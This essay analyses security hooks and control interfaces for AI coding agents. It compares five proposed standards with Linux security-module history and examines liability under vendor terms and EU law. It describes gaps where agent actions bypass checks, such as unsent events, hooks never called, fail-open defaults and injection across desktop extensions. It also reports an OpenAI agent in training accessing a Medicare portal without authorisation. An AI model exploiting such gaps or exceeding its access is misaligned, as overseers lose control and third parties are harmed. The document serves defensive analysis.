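Each harness has its own fixed part, so a company that uses several agents has to write the same rule several times. For example, a company might want its agents to install only approved software packages, because attackers have put data-stealing software in packages registered under names that language models tend to invent.

Gen tried to catch such installations with a security engine it built for several agent platforms. Křoustek reported in March 2026 that one platform supplied the package's name, its source and whether the user had asked for it. Another supplied only the text of the command. A third sent no event at all, so the engine couldn't block installations there that it could block on other platforms. Křoustek said that discovering these differences was the hardest part of the project.

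### How far the interfaces differ

The interfaces differ partly because the makers of coding agents had no shared list of events to start from. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter by a security consultant who also co-chairs one of the standards groups described below, argues that Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and other coding agents all developed hooks independently.

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a comparison of five harnesses, counts 7 types of hook in OpenCode, 11 in Gemini CLI and 12 in Qwen Code, and describes those in Codex and OpenHands as limited. Claude Code had 29 hook events by May, according to *GENESIS* (2026), which describes a system of agents for research on mobile networks. The system's developers found hooks less portable than agent definitions or skills, because both the events and the way to block an action depend on the harness. The counts alone are weak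 evidence of safety, since a harness with 29 events could still have a tool that triggers none of them.

A hook may not run even when it has been configured. *TokenEconomizer* (2026), which describes a system for controlling the cost of coding agents, used a pre-tool hook in Claude Code and Copilot's command-line tool to refuse shell commands that mentioned GitHub during its experiments. In the paper's tests, Codex 0.153.1 accepted a hook configuration but never called the hook. The paper says this was possibly a limitation of that version, though Codex also skips hooks that nobody has reviewed. The experiments had another safeguard, but a company relying on the hook alone would not have had one.

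*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Codex had adopted Claude Code's hook vocabulary and plugin format. This makes hooks easier to move between the two products, but the same word can still have different effects in each, as "ask" did in earlier versions of Codex.

### The cost of writing adapters

Without a common interface, somebody has to write an adapter for every pairing of an agent platform with a security product. For *M* platforms and *N* products, that is

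*M* × *N* adapters, compared with *M* + *N* if everyone supports one interface.

Connecting 5 products to 12 platforms takes 60 adapters if every pair needs its own, but only 17 if each product and platform needs just one adapter to a shared interface. The Model Context Protocol working group on interceptors gives this reduction as a reason for its proposal.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes Aegis, a system that supports 14 agent frameworks, nine in Python, four in JavaScript or TypeScript and one in Go. Aegis modifies the client libraries that programs use to communicate with a model, so it doesn't need the frameworks to offer hooks. When the model's reply contains a tool call, Aegis pauses the program and sends the call to a separate server. The server extracts the text from the call's inputs, scans it for 22 known attack patterns and applies the operator's policies. It then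 allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set its developers compiled. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them legitimate database queries, and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The tests covered known kinds of attack, so they don't show how well it would block new ones. Yuan and colleagues also exclude any action that a program takes without going through the modified libraries. Aegis doesn't depend on the platform's events, but an update to any of those libraries could require new work.

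*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes a library that evaluates each policy in one place and uses small adapters to translate the verdict into whatever each framework accepts as a refusal. For example, a hook refuses an action by returning "false" in one framework and by raising an error in another. Some frameworks offer no way to refuse an action before it happens, so the library's developers publish a table showing where enforcement is impossible. This is good practice and takes very little effort. A customer who reads the table can choose a different framework or add a sandbox before relying on a check that can't work.

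### Five proposals

Five proposals for common rules were public by June 2026. Gen wrote one of them, AARTS, and also makes Sage, which Help Net Security's *Open-source tool Sage puts a security layer* describes as an open-source security tool that installs in Claude Code as a plugin. The Agent Control Standard began at Zenity, a security company whose staff were coordinating it when it launched on 27 May. Microsoft, which sells agent platforms, released its Agent Control Specification six days later. Both names shorten to ACS, but they are separate and incompatible.

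AARM (Autonomous Action Runtime Management) belongs to a working group at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. According to Claw Times, AARM's author is Herman Errico, a product manager at the compliance-software company Vanta. The fifth proposal would add interceptors to MCP. Its advocates include Degiorgio and Chan of Bloomberg, which approaches the problem as a customer because it uses agents in its own financial products.

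Most of the other authors sell security products or agent platforms. A security company benefits whenever another host sends it events, while the host's maker does much of the work. This is a reason to give more weight to which hosts have adopted a proposal than to how many security companies support it.

| Proposal | Where checks can run | What conformance requires | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
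| AARTS | 19 hook points at launch, from the start of a session to its end | At the lowest of three levels, events at session start and before six kinds of tool call | A draft, with no outside adopters named at launch |
| Agent Control Standard | 16 hooks in the draft of version 0.1.0 | Six of those hooks, five possible verdicts and a running record of the session | No built-in support in major frameworks as of June; at OWASP since September |
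| Agent Control Specification | Eight intervention points | The host supplies the full context at each point and enforces the verdict | Public preview; part of Microsoft's own toolkit, with CrewAI's public support |
| AARM | Before every action, with no fixed list of hooks | Six mandatory requirements, or nine for the extended level | Security vendors, including Runlayer and Airia |
| MCP interceptors | MCP requests and responses, such as tool calls | Validators and mutators that run around each message | Formal acceptance still a goal in late November |

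### What a host has to do

*AARTS* (2026), the text of Gen's draft, divides the work among a host that sends events, an adapter that translates them and an engine that returns verdicts. The adapter converts each platform's tool names into common categories, so an engine can treat Cursor's "terminal" and Claude Code's "Bash" alike. Installing a package has its own category, even when the agent does it with a shell command. This separate category addresses Gen's original problem, provided the adapter recognises the command.

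The draft's table lists 20 hook points, one more than the announcement. Hosts need only two of them to conform at the first level, eight at the second and all 20 at the third. The first level also covers only some tools, including shell commands, file edits and package installation, but not the built-in tools that an agent might use to delete a file or query a database. A host could therefore truthfully claim first-level conformance even if its delete tool sends no event to an engine that guards against deletion.

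The draft is also unclear about who extracts details such as web addresses and file paths from a tool call. It requires the host to include them in the event, but elsewhere makes extraction the engine's responsibility. Two hosts could follow different instructions and give the same engine different information. Křoustek acknowledges that adapters need their own tests and calls a conformance suite a priority.

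In the Agent Control Standard, the separate program that judges actions is called a Guardian Agent. The host and the Guardian begin each session by agreeing on what both support. The draft standard's mandatory core covers the start and end of a session, incoming messages or triggers, tool calls, their results and the agent's responses. The host can add optional profiles for logging, digital signatures, tracking where data came from, or keeping a live inventory of the agent's models and tools. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) compares the standard to OpenTelemetry, a common format for data about how software is running. Fogel works for Pillar, a security company that helped found the standard and is adopting it in its own products.

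Microsoft's proposal centres on a manifest, a file that specifies which policy to apply at which point. In the proposal's example, one manifest stops an email agent from writing to people outside the company, and the same file works in a Python program and a Node program. The policy engine keeps no memory between calls, so if a rule depends on what the agent read earlier, the host has to include that history each time. The adapters attach to the hooks a framework already has, so they can't produce an event that the framework never sends.

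AARM is less an interface than a list of what a security system must achieve. Its *Conformance Requirements* first require a system to intercept every action before it runs. This is close to Anderson's complete mediation, and considerably stricter than the first level of AARTS. But builders decide how to meet the requirements, so two conforming products might share no interface that a customer could plug a policy into. Builders submit evidence of conformance to the working group for review. Airia (2026) announced in August that its gateway had passed. A gateway can intercept only the traffic that reaches it, so a customer still has to check that its agents cannot bypass it.

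The MCP proposal has the most clearly defined scope, because the working group's charter excludes the internal hooks of individual products and mentions Claude Code's by name. An interceptor could check a package installation requested through an MCP service, but not the same installation run through a built-in shell tool, unless the harness's maker extended the mechanism to that tool. This coverage may be enough for a company whose agents work mostly through MCP.

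### Why platforms might hold back

Support has come mainly from companies that judge agents' actions, and much less from those whose software would have to send the events. CrewAI, which makes an agent framework, is an exception. Microsoft also quotes IBM and KPMG, which tried the Agent Control Specification in its private preview, but largely as builders and users of agents for businesses.

Montenegro (2026), in *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization*, expects the incompatibility to last. Montenegro, an analyst at Futurum, also supplied a supportive quotation for the Agent Control Standard's launch. In June the standard's reference implementation was still only planned, and LangGraph, AutoGen and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK had not added built-in support. Montenegro argues that MCP spread because every platform gains when agents can communicate with more tools, but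 that control over which actions an agent may take helps a platform keep its customers. The release of two incompatible proposals within a week supports this prediction, as does Microsoft's decision to create its own.

I would be inclined to discount part of this argument.

 

Claude Code and Codex already let a customer's hook refuse a tool call, so a common standard would take away the vendors' control of the format more than their control of the decision. Codex uses Claude Code's vocabulary, which shows that a company will copy a competitor's format when that helps customers switch. But OpenAI still chooses which events Codex sends, which determines what a security engine can block. Montenegro also accepts that regulators could change the outcome by requiring platforms to work together.

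On 2 September the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), part of a long-established community that publishes security guidance, announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. The donation answers the complaint that one security company controlled the project, but it doesn't add events to any harness. OWASP's existing *Agent Observability Standard* has almost the same introduction as an earlier version of the Agent Control Standard, so the two probably share an origin.

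### One kernel, two kinds of policy

Linux had a large advantage in standardising hooks because the rival security projects all ran on the same kernel, and LSM gave them one set of hooks. Even so, Red Hat's systems and Fedora enable SELinux by default, while Ubuntu and Debian enable AppArmor, and neither module can load the other's policies.

AppArmor and SELinux differ in how they identify files as well as in their policy formats. To let a web server read the files in `/srv/reports`, an AppArmor administrator adds that path to the server's profile, while an SELinux administrator gives the files a label that web servers may read. If a user then moves a file from a home directory into `/srv/reports` on the same disk, AppArmor lets the server read it because its path is approved, but SELinux normally refuses because the file keeps its old label. A program that converted one policy into the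 other would have to guess which result the administrator wanted.

In 2025 openSUSE made SELinux the default for new installations of its Tumbleweed distribution, which had used AppArmor. The change needed no new kernel hooks, because the existing ones supported both. But openSUSE left existing installations on AppArmor, since moving them would have meant replacing their policies. A company that changed agent platforms under a common hook standard would likewise have to replace its policies if the new platform used a different policy language. Microsoft's specification accepts Rego and Cedar, for instance, while FORGE's rules are in a form of Datalog.

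The single upstream project (the official source from which distributors take their code) did give LSM's developers a shared place to make repairs. They could add a missing hook once for every module and every distributor that took the new kernel, as they did with the path hooks in 2008. The project also had Torvalds, who could end arguments such as the one over pathnames.

Agent platforms have neither. If Gen finds that a platform sends no event for package installations, it has to persuade that platform's maker to add one, and that fix doesn't help users of other platforms. Even platforms with a shared origin can have different hooks. Qwen Code started as a copy of Gemini CLI, but its developers have since replaced Gemini CLI's policy engine with a hook-based system that has a different number of events. The closest thing to a common upstream is Claude Code's vocabulary, which Anthropic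 can change without consulting those who copied it.

The Linux arrangement disadvantaged outsiders, as Handa's customers found when their supplier left out TOMOYO. A common upstream for agents would probably have similar gatekeepers. With several competing harnesses, a customer can at least switch to another one.

### What a common interface leaves open

Two hosts can send identical events and still treat the answers differently. If a company's hook denies an installation and a project's hook allows it, Claude Code blocks the installation. Under the AARTS draft, the host goes ahead by default, because the combined verdict is a denial only if every hook denies. The stated purpose of this rule is to keep an added hook from unexpectedly blocking work. A company could therefore move its hook unchanged to a host that follows the draft and lose its veto, unless it also changed the host's setting.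 Another part of the draft gives priority to the strictest of several "evaluation signals", which an implementer could easily misread as meaning that one hook's denial is enough to block an action.

The verdicts don't match either. AARTS has "allow", "deny" and "ask". The Agent Control Standard adds "modify" and "defer", and Microsoft's documentation lists "allow", "warn", "deny", "escalate" and "transform". An adapter can turn "escalate" into "ask" without much loss, but an AARTS host has no equivalent of "warn", so the adapter has to either allow the action or interrupt it. The proposals also differ on whether to fail open or closed.

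A shared decision engine removes some of these differences. Shaw (2026) tested this in *One Policy, Four Interception Points* using Oathpost, Shaw's own system, which can check an action in the agent's code, at an MCP gateway, at a network proxy or in a coding agent's hook. All four checkpoints use the same engine. Shaw ran the same test cases through each and compared the other three checkpoints' results with those from the agent's code. In all 1,865 comparisons where the other checkpoint could express the case and the engine received it, the decision, reasons and audit record were the same.

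Of the 1,540 cases that the engine could evaluate, the hook couldn't carry 1,188 (77%) and the MCP gateway couldn't carry 1,195. Most of these failures came from how Shaw had configured the test adapters. For the hook, the configuration caused 857 failures, and the other 331, about a fifth of the 1,540 cases, had other causes. Some loss is unavoidable, since a network proxy receives a destination but no description of the tool, while a wrapper in the agent's code receives the tool's inputs but no destination. A rule that depends on the missing information can't work there.

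The tests also exposed a fault in the hook's adapter. In five generated cases, the adapter didn't query the engine, and in sessions set to fail open it didn't stop the call. Shaw's hand-written cases had missed this. The policy and the engine were both correct, so testing either alone wouldn't have revealed the fault. The tests covered only one system and used artificial cases, but the method would suit any company that relies on one policy in several places.

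An interface also cannot supply a permission that nobody recorded. A user who asks an agent to repair a program approves a goal. The agent may then decide to install a package, and a hook can report the installation accurately even if there is no record of whether the user meant to allow it. Montenegro considers this a harder problem than incompatible hooks. A company can list the permitted actions in advance for narrow, predictable tasks, but somebody has to judge what to allow in open-ended ones.

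### The risk of standardising too early

Agents are still changing quickly, so a standard written now might put its hook points in the wrong places and make them hard to move. LSM's history partly supports this worry. Its early hooks lacked much of what RSBAC and AppArmor needed, and its developers have since added many more and changed how modules load, share hooks and store data. If they had frozen the 2002 design, few of the later modules would have worked properly.

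But starting early did little lasting harm to LSM, because its developers never promised to keep the internal interface stable. A developer who changes a hook can update every module in the official source in the same patch. Developers of outside modules have to update their own code, as Handa had to with AKARI.

Interfaces that other programs relied on were much harder to correct than LSM's internal functions. One was the file that gives a program only a single security label. Its 2024 replacement helps only programs rewritten to use it. A standard for agent hooks is more like that file than like the internal functions, because nobody can update Anthropic's harness, Gen's engine and a customer's adapter in a single patch.

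It therefore makes sense to standardise the check before a tool call first. All five proposals include one, and most harnesses already have it, so there is little risk of putting that hook in the wrong place. The proposals differ more on other hooks. AARTS has a hook for loading a plugin, while the Agent Control Standard handles new components through its optional inventory. Microsoft's eight points include none specifically for memory or for agents that start other agents. Leaving such hooks optional for now would let vendors find out which ones are useful.

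A host and a security engine may support different versions or optional parts of the same standard. Under the AARTS draft, a host that finds an engine incompatible with its version must log the failure and stop sending it events. The host should also tell the user, but it doesn't have to stop the agent. An automatic update to a harness could therefore leave a company's security engine idle while its agents keep working. The Agent Control Standard lets a Guardian refuse a session if the host lacks a profile that the Guardian's policy needs, which makes the mismatch much harder to overlook.

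## Who is responsible when a check is missing

Suppose an agent deletes a folder of customer records. The company running the agent had bought a security product, connected it to the harness's hooks and written a rule to protect that folder. The deletion could still have happened in four ways, and a different person could have prevented each one.

### Four kinds of gap

| Gap | What happened to the folder | Who could have prevented it | A Linux counterpart |
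|---|---|---|---|
| No hook exists | The harness sends no event when its delete tool runs | The runtime's maker | The five missing hooks that PeX's developers found |
| The module ignores the hook | The event arrives, but the security product handles only shell commands | The module's author | A security module that does nothing with a hook it needs |
| The policy is wrong | The rule names last year's folder | The policy writer | A file label that lets a web server read too much |
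| Nobody turned the check on | The hook never reached that laptop | The deployer | An administrator who starts the machine without AppArmor |

In practice, responsibility can be hard to assign to one party. If the runtime reports a deletion only as command text and the security module doesn't recognise it, the runtime's maker and the module's author have both contributed to the failure. A programmer working alone may be the module's author, the policy writer and the deployer at once. A runtime can also meet the lowest level of a published standard without sending an event for its delete tool, so its maker may have kept every promise it made.

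Blaming the deployer for a check that was off is often premature, because the runtime's maker chose the default. A user who leaves the default settings alone gets a sandbox in Codex but not in Claude Code. Likewise, if a check fails open when it crashes, either the vendor or someone else chose that setting.

To find out which gap it was, an investigator needs the harness's record of events sent and the module's record of events received. If the company kept only the security product's log, the investigator can't tell a missing event from a period with no activity.

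### How Linux divides the work

Kernel developers place the hooks, and each module's maintainers decide what to do with them. In *ANN*, Moore (2023) set written conditions for hooks and modules. A new hook must be generic enough for other modules to use, and at least one module in the official kernel must already do something useful with it. Code outside the official kernel doesn't count towards the second requirement, and neither does BPF LSM.

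Developers who submit a new Linux kernel security module must commit to maintaining it for an extended period, even if they leave the employer that paid for it. A later version of the rules, in *Linux Security Module Subsystem*, requires a succession plan from developers who can't make that commitment. Developers of new modules must also publish a test suite and describe the threats the module is meant to address.

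An older page in the Linux kernel documentation, *Linux Security Module Development*, explains that such descriptions let people compare a module's code with its goals and help distributions and users choose between modules. A description also helps to show whether ignoring a hook is a fault. If a module is supposed to control access to files but ignores a file-access hook, its maintainers have probably made a mistake, but they haven't if the module only restricts debugging.

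Distributions choose which modules to build and enable, and usually supply a starting policy. Administrators can then change it.

In May 2026 the Linux kernel developer Willy Tarreau tried to write down where the kernel project's responsibility ends. Tarreau (2026) explained in *Documentation* that automated bug-finding tools had increased the number of security reports, although most of the reports described ordinary bugs. A draft of the *Documentation* patch reserved the kernel's security mailing list for urgent flaws on "a correctly configured production system".

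According to *The Linux Kernel threat model*, in the kernel documentation, the kernel's default settings match its own threat model. Distributions have their own threat models and settings, which administrators may have to adjust. The project doesn't count a problem as a kernel vulnerability if it comes from a setting that explicitly weakens protection, an experimental feature or a kernel that is no longer supported. Anyone who finds a fault in a module from outside the official kernel source should report it to the module's vendor.

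The document lists two protections that the kernel guarantees by default, isolation between users and the limits that capabilities impose, but doesn't mention LSM in either guarantee. If an LSM hook is missing but the ordinary permissions still work, SELinux can't fully enforce its policy, yet it isn't obvious that the kernel has violated either guarantee. The developers who disagreed with each other over PeX's reports would probably disagree about this too.

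### Who assigns the vulnerability numbers

A CVE number is the standard public identifier for a known vulnerability. The kernel project assigns its own, and Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* describes the procedure:

- A number normally follows a fix. The team looks through the fixes in stable releases and numbers any that might affect security. Almost any kernel bug might, so the team is deliberately overcautious and issues a great many numbers.
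- Only the maintainers of the affected part of the kernel may dispute or change a number.
- If a flaw exists only because of a distribution's own changes, the distribution has to provide the number.
- Users have to work out whether a CVE affects them, because the team doesn't know which parts of the kernel they use.

Under this procedure, a missing hook would normally get a CVE number only after somebody had added the hook. If the maintainers decide that the kernel doesn't need it, the gap may never appear on the CVE list. An administrator who tracks CVEs carefully could still not know about the gap.

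The project took over vulnerability numbering partly because it believed that outsiders were abusing the system. It now tells users to treat as invalid any number that another group assigns to a supported kernel. The people who might have forgotten a hook therefore also judge whether forgetting it was a vulnerability. This is less worrying because anyone can read the kernel's code and fixes and publish a different opinion.

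### The antivirus thread of June 2024

Timur Chernykh, lead developer at the security company F.A.C.C.T., asked the LSM mailing list in June 2024 about better support for antivirus products and for endpoint detection and response (EDR), which watches a machine for signs of an attack. Chernykh wanted the kernel to provide one consistent stream of security events and a way for a program outside the kernel to block operations, as Apple does on Macs. Chernykh said existing Linux interfaces didn't let such a program pause a process, scan it and then allow it. Under this proposal, kernel developers would guarantee the code that supplied the events, and security vendors would protect the machine.

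Handa agreed that Linux lacked hooks for these products, but wanted the vendors to submit their kernel code for review. Schaufler didn't think the design would work. Every attempt he had seen since the early 1980s to control kernel events from outside the kernel had turned into a kernel add-on that performed poorly.

A developer who signs as Dr. Greg, and who was promoting a different security module, raised the question of liability in a reply to Handa. Dr. Greg argued that Linux had enough hooks and needed more flexible ways of using them. Dr. Greg also said that companies bought antivirus and EDR products for a political reason as well as technical ones, because paying a vendor to detect intrusions let them, at least ostensibly, "transfer the liability from themselves to another entity".

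This was one developer's opinion, not based on a contract or survey. The word "ostensibly" matters because buying a well-known product may protect the manager who chose it, but much of the cost of a failure stays with the customer. A month after the developer gave this opinion, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Delta Air Lines put its losses at $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped CrowdStrike's liability in the single-digit millions.

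The argument resumed in December 2025. Dr. Greg (2025), in *An opinion about Linux security*, quoted Chernykh's claim that most security modules on real servers are disabled or misconfigured, which leaves the responsibility with security vendors. The same message includes Schaufler's answer that Linux had never had an official interface for modules outside its own source and was not required to support them. Schaufler also disputed Chernykh's claim that the existing modules had prevented few attacks.

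Under Moore's rules, then, a missing hook can be nobody's responsibility. An outside vendor can't use its own product to justify a new hook, because only a module in the official kernel counts. The vendor could submit its module to the kernel, but Dr. Greg doubted that vendors would give away their "secret sauce". The maintainers have no duty to support the product, and the customer may believe that the vendor has taken care of everything.

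### What agent vendors promise and disclaim

OpenAI and Anthropic make firmer promises about their sandboxes than about their hooks. OpenAI calls its pre-tool hook only a guardrail. In its 2025 hooks reference, Anthropic said that users were solely responsible for the commands they configured, and that it gave no warranty and accepted no liability for damage from hooks. Its security guidance also made users responsible for reviewing commands before approving them.

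Even the firmer promises have conditions. OpenAI describes one of Codex's network checks as "best-effort" and advises users who face the kind of attack it guards against to add controls at a lower layer. Codex always asks before making a destructive call to an MCP tool if the tool is labeled as destructive. If a destructive tool lacks that label, its author has made the mistake, but OpenAI chose to rely on the author, and somebody at the company using Codex chose to install the tool.

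Users can also turn off both Codex's sandbox and its approvals with one option, whose name begins with "dangerously". The name helps accountability because anyone who reads the command afterwards can tell that the user turned them off deliberately. But OpenAI recommends the same option inside a Docker container where Codex's own sandbox can't run, provided the container supplies the isolation. Whoever set up the container is then responsible for that isolation.

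The legal terms shift most of the remaining risk to customers. OpenAI publishes the Codex command-line tool under the Apache licence, which supplies software "as is" and without warranty. Its consumer terms for users outside Europe have capped its liability at $100 or the previous twelve months' fees, whichever is greater. Anthropic's consumer terms have set a similar cap, but with six months' fees instead of twelve. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but a freelance programmer who loses a month's work to an agent can't expect much compensation.

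### The vendor's vulnerability or the user's configuration

Vendors do accept responsibility for some failures. In 2025 Anthropic published an advisory, CVE-2025-59829, for a fault that could let Claude Code read a file despite a user's rule denying access to it. OpenAI published CVE-2025-59532 for a fault in Codex that could extend the sandbox's writable area beyond the folder where the user had started work. Both companies released fixes. In the 17 advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected from agent products, the product had also done something the user's approval didn't cover.

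In February 2026, the security company LayerX reported that text from one Claude desktop extension could lead Claude to run commands through another. Anthropic declined to fix this, saying it fell outside the company's current threat model because users choose which extensions to install and what permissions to give them.

In these cases the vendor accepted responsibility when the product broke a limit the user had set, but not when it caused harm while staying within the permissions the user had given. The kernel's threat model has much the same dividing line. This rule is workable for a lawyer or a maintainer, but it assumes that users understand what a combination of permissions allows, and many don't.

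A missing hook event fits neither description, because the user has no setting for the harness to break and hasn't given permission for anything unusual. In May 2026, OpenAI listed the tools that Codex's hooks didn't cover and presented the gaps as limitations of an experimental feature. That was at least honest, and customers who read the page could plan around the gaps, but there was no advisory to alert those who hadn't read it.

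### The Medicare portal

A customer can sometimes discover that a check is missing, but an outsider affected by someone else's agent usually has to wait for the company that ran it to disclose it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that this happened during training, on an internal model without the safeguards of its public products.

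OpenAI had built the model, run the agent and decided which safeguards to apply. It couldn't point to a customer's settings or another company's module. The portal also had a vulnerability, which was the responsibility of Services Australia, the agency that runs it. Documents tabled in parliament show when each side learned of the incident, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out in Australian time:

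- **19 June:** The agent, which had been asked to research medical spending, retrieves public and non-public data from the portal.
- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of billions of past runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** Staff at the agency notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
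- **15 September:** The agency confirms the vulnerability.

OpenAI took 83 days to notify the agency, 29 of them after its own staff had recorded what happened. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reported Anthony Albanese's complaint about the delay.

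In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and admitted that it should have handled its response better. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the company named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed and set up a local taskforce.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet then reviewed both sides' actions in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The review found the timeliness and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, but called the company constructive after that. It also found that the government had designed and tested its procedures for malicious attacks, not for an incident like this one, so officials were slow to consider the wider implications. It recommended that the government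 consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. By November the government was planning a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

### What EU law assigns

Three EU laws divide these responsibilities in different ways.

| Law | Who has the duties | What bears on a missing check | When it applies |
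|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Human oversight, instructions, monitoring and logs | Originally from August 2026; a provisional deal in May 2026 moved most listed uses to December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers, with lighter duties for open-source stewards | Secure default settings, repairs and reporting | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
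| Revised Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers of products, including software | Compensation for harm from a defect, without proof of negligence | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

The AI Act comes closest to addressing the choice between built-in and pluggable checks. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system can build human oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. A provider may therefore leave a check to the deployer, but it has to tell the deployer which check is needed. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

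Most coding agents aren't high-risk under the Act, which reserves that category for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. But a company that uses a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants can take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider, even if it built nothing, because it has changed the agent's purpose.

The Act exempts research and testing before a model's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. If an internal model in training reached a live European government website, as OpenAI's did with an Australian one, lawyers could argue about whether that was exempt research or real-world testing.

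The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that companies sell or otherwise supply commercially in the EU, which probably includes a harness that users download. Manufacturers will have to provide secure default settings and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. This could make it harder for a vendor to blame users when a protection was off by default, though the law doesn't list which protections an agent needs.

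Manufacturers already have to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Exploitation only counts if the actor is malicious, so an agent that gets past a missing check by accident might not trigger this duty. A separate duty to report severe incidents could still apply.

The Act places most of the burden for Linux on companies that sell it. A distributor such as Red Hat counts as a manufacturer and has to check the components in its product, including the kernel. An open-source steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. It must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some problems, but can't be fined under the Act. Volunteers who contribute code have none of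 these duties, and neither does a company that writes a hook for its own laptops, because it hasn't put the hook on the market.

If an agent with a defective check deletes a home user's family photos, the user can claim compensation for the lost data under the revised Product Liability Directive, and the vendor can't use a disclaimer or a $100 liability cap to avoid the claim. If the same agent deletes a company's customer records, the company can't claim under the directive, which covers individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes. It has to rely on its contract and on national law. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

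A court would still have to decide whether a missing hook makes a harness defective. Under the directive, that depends on the safety people are entitled to expect, and a page that lists a hook's limits might lower that expectation. If two manufacturers are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from either and leave them to divide it, so the home user doesn't have to work out which of the four gaps caused the damage.

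### One vendor in control

Building a check into the core makes it easier to say who was at fault. The check doesn't depend on a separate module that could miss an event or that someone has to install on each laptop. If the vendor also writes the policy and doesn't let customers turn the check off, the vendor is responsible for almost any gap.

But naming the responsible company only helps if outsiders can learn that something went wrong. OpenAI held every role in the Medicare incident, and the agency didn't know for 83 days that OpenAI's agent had entered its portal. A vendor with sole control keeps the logs, decides what counts as a vulnerability and chooses when to announce it. Kernel maintainers also judge their own mistakes, but in public. Codex is partly open to the same scrutiny because OpenAI publishes its code and the default policy of its reviewer agent, but outsiders can't inspect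 the models or the servers they run on.

When only the vendor controls enforcement, customers also have to wait for the vendor to fix any gaps. Handa's customers knew who had left TOMOYO out, but they still couldn't add it. With a hook, a team can add a missing check itself while it waits for the vendor's fix.

Hooks can also help establish responsibility even when the vendor's own checks do all the blocking. A company can attach a module that only copies each event to a log the vendor doesn't control. The log will miss any action for which the harness sends no event, so the company should also record network traffic and file changes at the operating system level. After an incident, if a deletion appears in the operating system's record but not in the hook's log, that is good evidence that the harness never sent the event.
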